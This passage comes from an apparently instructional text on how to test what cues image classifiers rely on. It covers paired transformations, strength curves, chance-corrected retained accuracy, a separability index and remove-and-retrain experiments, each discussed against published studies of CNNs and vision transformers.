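Every transformation has side effects, so it is sensible to remove the same property in two ways. Burgert and colleagues paired patch shuffle with patch rotation, the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, and grayscale with channel shuffle. The two transformations in each pair mostly gave similar results across their collections of everyday, medical and satellite images.

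Agreement between two operations is stronger evidence when they have different side effects. Patch shuffling and patch rotation put seams in the same places, so a network that is merely sensitive to seams would do badly on both. Patch shuffling and grid distortion make a better pair for testing shape, because only patch shuffling adds seams and only grid distortion stretches texture. For texture, one can pair the bilateral filter, which removes detail, with color-preserving stylization, which replaces it. For color, one can pair ordinary grayscale with a contrast-preserving conversion if the concern is lost edges, or with channel shuffle if the concern is the colorless look. *Crystal or jelly?*, a study of how people perceive translucent materials, used the first of these color pairs, repeating part of its grayscale experiment with a contrast-preserving conversion and 20 new observers.

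It is best to fix the pair of operations and their settings before looking at the model's accuracy, and to report both results. Otherwise researchers may keep whichever operation supports the answer they expect. Both operations should also pass the image metrics and the human check at the chosen settings, since a weak blur and a strong stylization will give different results simply because they differ in strength.

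If the two transformations cause similar drops in accuracy and have little in common except that they remove the target property, it is more plausible that the model relies on that property. This does not prove reliance, because both sets of images are also unfamiliar to the model, in different ways.

If the results disagree, the experimenter should not average them, because either at least one drop depends on something other than the shared target or the two operations remove different parts of it. Burgert and colleagues found a few such cases. Networks trained on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin lesion pictures, lost more accuracy under channel shuffle than under grayscale. These networks may have relied on color and been misled more by a wrong color than by a missing one, but unfamiliarity would explain the result equally well, since green or blue skin is stranger than gray skin. On DermaMNIST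 and on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood cell pictures, networks lost less accuracy under patch rotation than under patch shuffle. Rotation leaves every square in place, so these networks may need the rough position of things more than unbroken contours.

The next step is to list what differs between the two operations and test that difference on its own, as Burgert and colleagues did when they pasted seams onto intact pictures. Until someone has done this, the results support the claim that the network loses accuracy when its pictures are cut up and shuffled, but not the claim that it relies on shape.

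## Grading the strength and comparing different transformations

Most transformations have a strength setting, such as the width of a blur or the number of squares in a shuffle, and the accuracy drop depends heavily on it. Burgert and colleagues shuffled images with grids of several sizes. With a two-by-two grid, their ResNet-50 with basic training retained 92% of its accuracy, and one with a modern training recipe retained 98%. These figures fell to 55% and 84% with a four-by-four grid, and to 7% and 34% with an eight-by-eight grid. Someone who tested only the two-by-two grid would conclude that neither network relies on the arrangement of the parts and that the two barely differ, while someone who tested only the eight-by-eight grid would conclude that both rely on it heavily.

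It is better to test several settings, from the untouched picture up to the point where the target property is gone, and plot accuracy against strength. Five to ten settings are typical. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, records accuracy at five levels for each of 16 kinds of image degradation and at ten levels in another test. Even grayscale conversion, which seems to be all or nothing, can be graded by blending the original picture x with its gray version:

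x_s = (1 − s) · x + s · gray(x).

At s = 0.5 every color is half as vivid, and at s = 1 the picture is fully gray.

A transformation's setting is a poor choice of horizontal axis for plotting accuracy. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) examined the five-level severity scales common in robustness benchmarks. Two widely used programs offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but the same level applies a different amount of blur in each. Even within one program, the levels are unevenly spaced, and for some operations the measured distortion barely rises from one level to the next. A sudden fall in accuracy between levels 3 and 4 may therefore reflect only an unusually large increase in distortion between those levels.

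Becker and colleagues suggest measuring how much the pictures change at each level l, averaged over N pictures:

d_l = (1/N) Σₙ d( x⁽ⁿ⁾, x_l⁽ⁿ⁾ ).

Here x_l⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th picture at level l, and d is a measure that compares it with the original. The three measures they use are PSNR, which is based on squared pixel differences; SSIM; and LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network computes from the two pictures. They use these to describe distortion, not to estimate how hard the task has become. For a test of reliance, the most useful axis is how much of the target property is left, such as the texture score after a blur.

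### Retained accuracy, plain and corrected for chance

The vertical axis also needs a decision, because networks start from different accuracies. Plain retained accuracy is

R = A_trans / A_orig,

where A_orig is the accuracy on the original pictures and A_trans the accuracy on the transformed ones. Its weakness is that a network that has lost all useful information can still guess. With C equally common classes, guessing is right 1/C of the time, so the chance-corrected version is

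R_c = (A_trans − 1/C) / (A_orig − 1/C).

This corrected value equals 1 when accuracy does not fall and 0 when the network does no better than guessing. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, plain retained accuracy is 0.67 regardless of the number of classes. The corrected value is also 0.67 for a task with 1,000 classes, but only 0.25 for a task with two, where guessing already gives 50%.

Burgert and colleagues used the plain ratio to compare people and networks on 16 categories, and the corrected one to compare collections with different numbers of classes. The correction makes little difference with 16 categories. It would lower the basic ResNet-50's result from 28% to about 23% under a six-by-six shuffle, and from 80% to about 78% under bilateral filtering.

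The corrected formula can mislead when classes are unequal in size. If 90% of the test pictures show healthy tissue, a network that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time, far above 1/C. Averaging the accuracy class by class avoids this. The formula also magnifies noise when a network's original accuracy was barely above chance. On RetinaMNIST, a collection of retina photographs in five grades, Burgert and colleagues' network reached a class-averaged accuracy of 44%, only 24 points above chance, so each point of accuracy it loses lowers the corrected value by about four points.

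Results also depend on the rule for counting an answer as correct. In the 16-category comparison, Burgert and colleagues accepted an answer only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5, so a network could rank the right category first and still be marked wrong. When they accepted the top-ranked category instead, the basic ResNet-50 retained 36% under the six-by-six shuffle rather than 28%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, retained 75% rather than 65%. The order of the conditions stayed much the same, but the scoring rule alone changed these results by eight and ten points, which is a reason to give small differences little weight.

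### What the form of a curve can show

If accuracy collapses while the target property is still largely present, the loss of that property is an unlikely cause. For example, at s = 0.1 in the grayscale blend, colors are only slightly paler and a red berry is still plainly red. A network that fails at this setting is probably reacting to something else about the picture.

A network may also fail early because it depends only on the part of the property that disappears first. A mild blur erases the finest grain but leaves coarser texture, so a network that uses only the finest grain would fail even though it relies on texture. An accuracy curve that dips and then recovers is easier to interpret. If accuracy is lower at medium strength than at high strength, and the property only shrinks as strength increases, the missing property can't explain the extra loss at medium strength.

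Reliance should make accuracy decline smoothly as the transformation gets stronger, but fragility can too. In the invented task, model A follows color, while model B follows shape but also reacts to n, a quantity that is 0 in all training images. Removing color at strength s shrinks the color signal from ±1 to ±(1 − s) and raises n from 0 to s.

Suppose A reads the color with a random error anywhere between −1 and 1. It then gets the color right with probability 1 − s/2, and its accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45s. Suppose B answers "positive" once n passes a threshold that varies across images, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At strength s, n has passed the threshold for a fraction s of the images. B is right on half of those and on 90% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.90 − 0.40s. Both declines are smooth, and after correction for chance both curves are exactly 1 − s, even though A depends completely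 on color and B doesn't depend on it at all.

Something similar happens with real networks. The control in which Burgert and colleagues pasted seams onto unshuffled pictures covered three grid sizes, which gives a strength curve for seams alone:

| Network | Grid | Retained with seams only | Retained after full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 2 × 2 | 95% | 92% |
| | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
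| | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 2 × 2 | 98% | 98% |
| | 4 × 4 | 87% | 84% |
| | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 × 2 | 99% | 98% |
| | 4 × 4 | 96% | 86% |
| | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

The basic ResNet-50's accuracy falls steadily from 95% to 54% even though every square is still in its place. The other two networks have almost the same shuffle curves, but they differ in how much of the loss seams alone can explain. For the modern ResNet-50, seams account for 13 of the 16 points lost at the four-by-four grid and 45 of 66 at the eight-by-eight grid. For ConvNeXtV2 at the finest grid, they account for only 9 of 65. These shares are rough because the effects of seams and shuffling need not add up. Still, much of the modern ResNet-50's apparent need for shape may be sensitivity to the straight lines between squares, which the shuffle curves alone would not reveal.

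How abruptly accuracy falls also depends on the kind of distortion. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) scored abruptness for 285 combinations of 41 visual systems and 11 experiments. One summary measure of a system was associated with a more abrupt collapse in experiments that added noise, but with a smoother decline in experiments that manipulated the picture's own signal. A steep curve for a network under one transformation is therefore weak evidence that its curve will be steep under another.

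### Three levels of stylization

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a short strength curve to test image classifiers for reliance on texture. They trained the classifiers with help from a language model, using two methods. One pushed the network to treat pictures as similar when the written descriptions of their classes were similar. The other inserted a frozen piece of a language model between the image network and its final layer. They then stylized TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, at three levels of alpha, a number that sets how far the style picture's features replace the photograph's own texture.

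Both kinds of language-guided network held up better than the ordinary one as stylization increased, and Gowda and colleagues conclude that language guidance reduces texture bias. Testing three levels of stylization shows that the advantage does not depend on a single choice of alpha. But the networks already differed on ordinary TinyImageNet pictures, where the baseline was right 58.7% of the time and the network trained with class descriptions 65.6%. If stylization halved both networks' accuracy, the second would still lead by more than three points. Comparing retained accuracy, the share of its original accuracy that each network keeps, would correct for this initial difference.

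Alpha is also an uncertain measure of how much texture has been removed. Kim and colleagues point out that stylization gives no explicit control over the balance between shape and texture, and that one often dominates. A higher alpha may blur an object's outline as well as replace its surface, and the amount of blurring may vary with the style picture.

The networks may simply cope better with unfamiliar images in general, which would flatten a stylization curve without any change in their use of texture. Gowda and colleagues also tested them on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects. The baseline scored 10.6%, the network trained with descriptions 15.0%, and the one with the inserted language block 12.1%. However, Gowda and colleagues found a shift toward shape on cue-conflict images, which is separate evidence that the use of texture changed.

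### Removing or masking one frequency band at a time

Choosing a scale is harder when the curves are for different properties, because the experimenter must decide what counts as equal strength. This problem arose early in studies of spatial frequency.

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether CNNs depend especially on fine detail. They divided the frequencies into bands with equal total energy, ten for larger pictures and five for small ones, whereas earlier studies had drawn the line between low and high frequencies by hand. They then removed one band at a time by converting each picture into its wave patterns, setting the waves in that band to zero, and converting the result back.

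On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, removing the low bands reduced accuracy the most, but it also changed the pictures the most. When Abello and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels, the middle and high bands had the largest effect. The same networks and pictures therefore give opposite rankings depending on whether the drop is divided by the size of the change.

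The two scales differ because the study defines energy as the sum of the waves' sizes, while the squared pixel change depends on the squares of those sizes. Suppose a low band holds 10 waves of size 10 and a high band holds 100 waves of size 1. The sizes add up to 100 in both bands, but the squares add up to 1,000 in the low band and 100 in the high band, so removing the low band causes ten times the squared pixel change. Neither number measures how much a band helps to tell a dog from a frog. Abello and colleagues suggest estimating that by training networks on each band alone.

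Another approach keeps all of the picture's frequencies and adds noise to one band. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks this way. They converted ImageNet pictures to gray and cut their contrast to 20% to leave room for the noise, which they added at four strengths in each of seven bands. Each band was one octave wide, meaning a doubling of frequency. For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50% on a 16-category task.

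This method fixes the drop in accuracy and compares the strengths that cause it, whereas the usual comparison applies equal strengths and compares the drops. One number then summarizes each strength curve, and the numbers for different bands share a unit. People were sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide. The networks' bands were wider, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for a ResNet-50 hardened against adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors.

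Noise in a band is unfamiliar too, however, so a network may fail when noise appears at frequencies it never uses. Even without noise, only 20 of the 76 networks reached 50% accuracy on the gray, low-contrast pictures before Subramanian and colleagues rescaled the pixel values to match the networks' training data. They note that in people, masking a band with noise and filtering it out give different results, so the two methods do not measure quite the same thing.

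The 2023 study suggested that networks with narrower, more human-like bands might resist adversarial attacks better. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Among networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual system, reliance on the human band correlated almost perfectly with resistance to attack (rank correlation 0.98). But when they pushed ordinary networks toward relying on that band, resistance got worse.

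Phase scrambling keeps the size of every wave in a frequency band but shifts the waves at random, so the band keeps its energy and loses its structure. Training networks on pictures with the unwanted bands scrambled changed their reliance more precisely than training on pictures with those bands filtered out. Phase scrambling may also be useful for test pictures, because it removes a band's content without leaving a gap in the spectrum, though the scrambled patterns look strange in their own way.

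### Local shape or texture

The best-known recent dispute over unequal strength concerns shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues gave 12 networks the same pictures as their human volunteers, with the three-by-three shuffle as the test of global shape, the six-by-six shuffle as the test of local shape, and the bilateral filter as the test of texture. These are some of the retained accuracies:

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Grayscale |
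|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The gap between 80% and 28% for the basic ResNet-50 is central to Burgert and colleagues' case that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely more on local shape than on texture. When they repeated the comparison over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% lost more accuracy to the six-by-six shuffle than to the filter. Exceptions included corn, guacamole and stone wall, which are mostly surface texture. When they removed two properties at once, networks also did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very badly with only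 color. On satellite and aerial pictures, by contrast, smoothing away texture substantially reduced accuracy.

The image metrics give some support to the objection from Jiang and colleagues that the two operations may destroy different amounts of category information. By these metrics, the filter removes its target much less completely than the six-by-six shuffle does. People retained almost the same accuracy under the three-by-three shuffle and the bilateral filter, so those two are roughly matched in difficulty for humans. At those settings, 11 of the 12 networks lost slightly more accuracy under the filter, but with the six-by-six grid, all 12 lost more under the shuffle. The ranking of "shape" and "texture" therefore depends on the size of the squares. Burgert and colleagues would answer that the two grids test different properties, global and local shape, but a finer grid is also a stronger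 shuffle.

But lost information can't fully explain the 28%, because people could still name most of the shuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 49 points below people under that shuffle and only 18 points below them under the filter. So shuffling hurts this network's accuracy in particular, either by breaking up local shape or by adding unfamiliar seams.

### The Semantic Degradation Index

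Jiang and colleagues developed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) to put both kinds of damage on a single scale. It uses simple image features, without a neural network, to estimate how much harder it has become to tell the categories apart.

The method first turns each picture into a long list of numbers. It shrinks the picture to 128 by 128 pixels and takes 21 regions from it (the whole picture, its four quarters and its sixteen sixteenths). Within each region and color channel, a wavelet-packet decomposition separates the content into patterns of different sizes and directions. The list records each pattern's strength at each position, on a logarithmic scale so that a few large values don't dominate.

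They then build a reference space from the 800 clean pictures. After putting all features on a common scale, they use principal component analysis to compress the list to at most 512 numbers that capture most of the variation. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the directions in which the categories are far apart relative to the spread within each category. With 16 categories, there are at most 15 such directions. The space is then fixed, and every transformed picture goes through the same steps.

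Let zᵢ be the position of picture i under some condition, μₖ the average position of the nₖ pictures in category k, and μ the average of all the pictures. The scatter between categories and the scatter within them are

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²,

S_W = Σₖ Σ_(i in k) ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖².

Separability is their ratio, with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero:

J = S_B / (S_W + ε).

The index is the share of the clean pictures' separability that the transformation has removed:

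SDI = 1 − J_trans / J_clean.

For example, suppose two cats are at −3 and −1 on a line and two dogs are at 1 and 3. The category averages are −2 and 2, so S_B = 2·4 + 2·4 = 16. Each animal is one unit from its category average, so S_W = 4 and J = 4. If a blur moves the cats to −2 and 0 and the dogs to 0 and 2, the averages become −1 and 1. S_B falls to 4 and S_W stays at 4, so J = 1 and the SDI is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

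Jiang and colleagues computed the SDI for many settings of Gaussian blur (their texture test) and grid distortion (their shape test), then plotted retained accuracy against SDI. Over the SDI values that both operations cover, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur. The researchers conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least as these two operations measure it.

### How far the reply goes

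Matching can't take all the credit for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used grid distortion instead of patch shuffle and Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. Their own pilot results show how much this matters. Before any matching, they tested each network at one representative setting of each operation:

| CNN | Retained under blur | Retained under grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
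| ResNet-50 | 64.13% | 72.27% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.42% | 74.52% |
| EfficientNet | 75.49% | 72.65% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.51% | 70.00% |
| MobileNetV4 | 70.96% | 72.09% |

Four of the five models lost more accuracy to blur even before matching by SDI. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, so it doesn't explain most of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. Some of the accuracy lost under blur may also be due to lost shape information, since Gaussian blur preserves outlines less well than bilateral filtering does. Isolating the effect of matching would require comparing patch shuffle and bilateral filtering at equal SDI values.

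The index also has a statistical weakness, because Jiang and colleagues fit the reference space to the same 800 clean pictures they use to measure baseline separability. With up to 512 components for 800 pictures, discriminant analysis can find directions that separate the categories partly by chance. If all 512 features were noise, they would still account for about 64% (512/799) of the variation in the category labels, and J would be about 1.8. On new pictures, J would be close to zero.

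Some of the clean separability is therefore probably due to chance in this set of pictures. A transformation that moves the pictures within the fitted space can remove that part without removing anything a classifier could use, and blur and grid distortion may remove it at different rates. It isn't clear which of the two this would favor. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but if those use the same fitted space, they share the problem. Fitting the space on one set of clean pictures and computing every J on another would avoid this, and ImageNet has enough pictures to do it.

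Even a perfectly fitted index depends on its features. Wavelet patterns may miss category information that a network can use, or include information that it can't. If they understate what blur destroys, a blur removes more usable information than a distortion with the same SDI, and the networks would lose more accuracy under blur without relying more on texture. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the operations, models, dataset and reference space, and that the SDI doesn't make two transformations identical.

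The SDI does not measure unfamiliarity, so two transformations with equal SDI can differ greatly in how unfamiliar their images are to a network. If a transformation adds 100 to every position in the earlier example of cats and dogs on a line, the cats move to 97 and 99 and the dogs to 101 and 103. Both scatters are unchanged, so J is still 4 and the SDI is 0, yet every picture is now far from anything in the clean set. A classifier that learned to call everything above 0 a dog would label all four animals dogs, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

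Comparing networks under a single transformation doesn't require the index. Every network receives the same images with the same information missing, so unequal damage can't explain differences between their results. At the representative settings in Jiang and colleagues' study, the five vision transformers retained 84% on average under blur, compared with 68% for the five CNNs, and 84% under grid distortion, compared with 72%. The networks had different training recipes, so unequal familiarity with the transformed images could still explain these gaps.

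Neither side of the dispute trained networks on the altered pictures to separate reliance from unfamiliarity. Burgert and colleagues trained some networks with only random crops and flips, and used pretrained networks for the rest. Jiang and colleagues used only pretrained networks in the experiments described in their main text. The evidence therefore supports statements about particular operations: a basic ResNet-50 performs poorly under a six-by-six shuffle, and the five CNNs perform worse under blur than under grid distortion at equal SDI. It does not yet support a ranking of shape and texture, because each loss in accuracy combines reliance and unfamiliarity in unknown proportions.

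## Training a new model on the transformed images

A network may fail on gray pictures because they no longer contain enough information to tell the classes apart. An experimenter can test this by training a new network on gray pictures, so that they are familiar to it. If the new network classifies gray pictures well, they still contain enough information.

The experimenter applies the transformation, at one fixed strength, to every training and test picture. They then train new networks on the transformed training set, using the original architecture and training recipe, and measure accuracy on the transformed test set. The new networks should start from random weights, because networks pretrained on ordinary photographs may keep features that suit those photographs.

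Training results vary by chance, so accuracy should be averaged over several networks. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each version of their data, each from a different random start. On ImageNet pictures with 90% of the pixels removed, the five averaged 63.53%, give or take 0.13 points. The original classifier's accuracy should also be averaged over several networks, each tested on both ordinary and transformed pictures. If those runs vary by 0.13 points too, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 0.13 × √(2/5), or about 0.08 points, so even a one-point difference would be easy to distinguish from chance variation.

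A patch shuffle should use a new random arrangement for every picture. If all pictures share one arrangement, each square in the shuffled picture always comes from the same place in the original (the middle square is always the old top left corner, say). A network can then still learn to use the layout, even though it looks scrambled to a person.

The main drawback is the amount of training required, since a strength curve needs new networks at every transformation strength. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered versions of three image datasets and trained five networks on each.

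### The persistent part and the recovered part

Let A_orig be the original network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, A_trans its accuracy on transformed pictures, and A_retr the average accuracy of the retrained networks on transformed pictures. The original drop then splits into two parts:

A_orig − A_trans = (A_orig − A_retr) + (A_retr − A_trans).

The persistent part, A_orig − A_retr, is the accuracy loss that remains after retraining. The recovered part, A_retr − A_trans, is the accuracy loss that retraining undoes. The persistent part is roughly the effect of missing information, but the recovered part is not necessarily the effect of unfamiliar input alone.

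The persistent part of the accuracy drop is evidence about what the original network used. If that network used only information that survives the transformation, another network could, in principle, give the same answers from the transformed images alone and be just as accurate. So if even the best possible network for transformed images is less accurate than the original, the original must have used something that the transformation removed.

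The same reasoning gives a minimum for the accuracy drop caused by reliance on color. If each test picture were replaced with a randomly chosen natural picture that has the same gray version but may have different colors, the original network's answers would be related to the true labels only through the gray version. Its accuracy therefore couldn't exceed the best accuracy possible on gray pictures, so it would fall by at least the persistent part. Unfamiliar input couldn't cause this drop, because all the replacement pictures are natural.

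This argument has two weak points. First, the transformation can also remove information other than the target property, such as an outline that disappears in gray, and the network may have relied on that instead. Second, training rarely finds the best possible network. Hooker and colleagues tuned their training settings once for each dataset and kept them for all the altered versions. Settings that suit ordinary images may suit altered ones less well, which would overstate the persistent part of the accuracy drop. Trying a few other settings on the transformed images is an easy way to check for this.

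The recovered accuracy may come from the new network's familiarity with the transformed images, or from cues that the original network never used. In the invented example of models A and B, retraining recovers 40 points for both, although only A used color. The minimum estimate of reliance can also be far too low. For A, it is 5 points, while the true reliance is 45.

### Two historical cases with nearly the same split

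Two experiments from 2018 show that the split reveals little by itself. In one, Hooker and colleagues removed pixels at random. In the other, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, their stylized copy of ImageNet. They reported top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. Hooker and colleagues reported top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-ranked label.

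| | 90% of pixels removed (top-1) | Stylization (top-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary pictures | 76.68% | 92.9% |
| Original network, transformed pictures | 0.5% | 16.4% |
| Retrained network, transformed pictures | 63.53% | 79.0% |
| Persistent part | 13.15 points | 13.9 points |
| Recovered part | 63.03 points | 62.6 points |

Retraining recovered just over 80% of the drop in both cases, though the close match is partly a coincidence because the scoring rules differ. Attributing the recovered share to unfamiliar input would imply that most of each drop had nothing to do with the removed information.

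For stylization, there is direct evidence against that conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues also gave both networks cue-conflict images. Of the answers that matched either cue, 22% followed shape for the original network and 81% for the retrained one. The retrained network had learned to classify pictures differently, beyond becoming familiar with stylized images. Some of the 62.6 recovered points must be due to that change, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

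Nobody ran a comparable test on the networks retrained on images with missing pixels, so it is unknown whether they use the same cues as the original network or different ones, such as coarse color and layout.

### Networks that can only use small patches

Geirhos and colleagues also repeated the experiment with BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that collect evidence from small squares of the picture and can't use relations over longer distances. The number in each name is the width, in pixels, of the largest square the network can use. Accuracies are top-5, and the column headings give the kind of picture used for training, then the kind used for testing.

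| Network | Photos, photos | Photos, stylized | Stylized, stylized | Stylized, photos | Persistent part | Recovered part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 13.9 | 62.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 51.0 | 26.8 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 60.0 | 8.6 |

A network that sees only 9-by-9-pixel squares of an image classifies 70.0% of images correctly when trained and tested on photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylized pictures. Geirhos and colleagues base their claim that stylization removes local texture cues on this result.

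The BagNets also help to interpret the ResNet-50's recovery. Both kinds of network trained on stylized pictures, so the painted look was familiar to both, yet BagNet-9 recovered 8.6 points and the ResNet-50 recovered 62.6. Familiarity was therefore not enough. The network also needed another cue to learn, and the ResNet-50 could use shapes that extend across the picture. (BagNets are weaker networks in general and may cope less well with any harder task, which could explain some of the gap.)

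These results show what a network can learn from stylized pictures, not how the original ResNet-50 worked. The original might already have used large shapes but failed because the painted textures were unfamiliar. The part of the accuracy drop that remains after training on stylized pictures also depends on the architecture. It was 14 points for one design and 60 for another on the same pictures, so it would be wrong to describe stylization as removing a fixed amount of information.

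Perhaps the most surprising result is that a ResNet-50 trained only on stylized pictures reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs, higher than its 79.0% on new stylized pictures. The same architecture trained on photographs reached 16.4% on stylized pictures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the features learned from stylized pictures generalize well. A network that relies on shape should do well on photographs, because their shapes are intact.

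But the training sets also differ in variety. The stylized set contains the textures of tens of thousands of paintings, so a photograph's natural texture may have been just another style to the network trained on it, whereas the network trained on photographs had seen nothing like a painted cat. The asymmetry therefore fits both explanations. It does show that testing a network on a kind of picture absent from its training doesn't always cause a large drop in accuracy. The reverse test is worth running whenever one retrains, because it needs no further training.

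### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues developed their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), to evaluate feature attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a network's answer. A common way to check the scores is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. Because deletion also makes the images unfamiliar to the network, Hooker and colleagues replaced those pixels with the average color in both the training and test images, then trained new networks. If the attribution method is good, removing the pixels it scores highest should cause a large drop in accuracy even after retraining.

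When models were retrained on the altered images, deleting the pixels that three popular methods (gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) scored highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels. Without retraining, deleting the top-scoring pixels cut accuracy steeply, which made the scores look good. Two other methods average squared scores or compute their variance over noisy copies of each picture. After retraining, deleting their top-scoring pixels reduced accuracy far more than deleting random ones.

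To show that ROAR gives the right verdict, Hooker and colleagues built an artificial task with 16 variables:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with the label positive when z > 0.

Here z, η and ε are random for each example, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four variables depend on z. The researchers trained a linear model to predict the label, then deleted variables in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that do not depend on z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until those twelve (75% of the variables) were gone.

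They treat the fall in accuracy without retraining as a false alarm because the deleted variables were uninformative. But their formula suggests that the original model did use those variables. The noise η enters all 16 variables and is about ten times as strong as the signal, so an accurate linear model has to subtract it. The variables without z help with that because they measure η.

Retraining can restore all the lost accuracy even when the original model depended heavily on the variable that was removed. For example, let x₁ = η + z/10, x₂ = η − z/10 and x₃ = η. A model that computes x₁ − x₃ obtains z/10 and is always right. If we set x₃ to its average of 0, the same model obtains η + z/10 and is right only about 53% of the time. A retrained model can compute x₁ − x₂ instead and is always right, so the persistent part of the drop is zero.

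So retraining correctly shows that the label can be predicted without x₃, but it hides the original model's reliance on x₃. A photograph's background might play the role of x₃. It may be unrelated to the class but still help a network judge the lighting, and therefore the object's color.

### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks they test are not the network whose pixel scores they are judging. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is a fair defense of how they interpret the drop that remains after retraining, but it doesn't help interpret the accuracy that retraining recovers.

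How different can two networks of the same design be? Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, provide some striking numbers. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they masked pixels step by step, always choosing the one whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% were left (about 50 pixels). They compared these chosen pixels with a random 5%. These are the results for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50:

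| Pixels kept | Network trained on full pictures | Networks trained on such subsets |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | – |
| Chosen 5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | 10.1% | 51.3% |

When only a random 5% of an image's pixels remain, the original network does no better than guessing, and retraining recovers 41 of the 85 accuracy points lost. The original network loses almost no accuracy when the 5% is chosen rather than random. Both kinds of image are equally blank and look nothing like a photograph, so blankness alone did not cause the failure on random pixels.

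However, the chosen pixels did not work well for other trained networks. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the images correctly from those pixels, and networks of two other designs classified 29.2% and 27.5% correctly. But when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the chosen pixels, even those with a different design from the network used to choose the pixels performed well. A retrained network's success therefore shows that the pictures contain a pattern this kind of network can learn, but not that another network, already trained on full pictures, responds to that pattern.

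Carter and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. Inception v3, another CNN, reached 71.4% accuracy when trained and tested on a chosen 10% of each picture's pixels, compared with about 77.5% for the standard version on full pictures. They conclude that the benchmarks contain real statistical patterns that people can't see. When four volunteers were shown CIFAR-10 pictures with only 5% of the pixels, they named 19.2% correctly.

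The selection may have made the task easier, though. It used the whole picture and the first network's answer to determine which pixels to keep, so the positions of the remaining pixels could themselves reveal the class. Fixed operations such as grayscale conversion don't have this problem, because they apply the same rule to every picture without using a network.

### Redundant cues

Retraining can also hide reliance when two cues carry the same information. If color and shape each suffice to identify a fruit, a network that uses only color will fail on gray pictures, but one retrained on gray pictures will use shape and be as accurate as the original was on color pictures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under ROAR may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is removed, so they delete pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

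Removing pixels in stages can expose redundancy because the later stages eventually delete the duplicates too. This works less well for properties. Making pictures progressively grayer never removes shape, so it can't reveal that shape was a substitute for color. Detecting the substitute requires retraining with both properties removed. If accuracy holds when either property is removed but drops when both are, the properties are redundant for the task, and retraining can't determine which one the original network used.

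### Leftover information and the form of the gap

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object that ROAR requires a good attribution method to find all the information relevant to the task, although a network may use only some of it. The retrained network then learns from information the first one did not use, which makes the method look worse than it is. The ResNet-50 that learned shape when retrained on stylized pictures is an example of the same effect.

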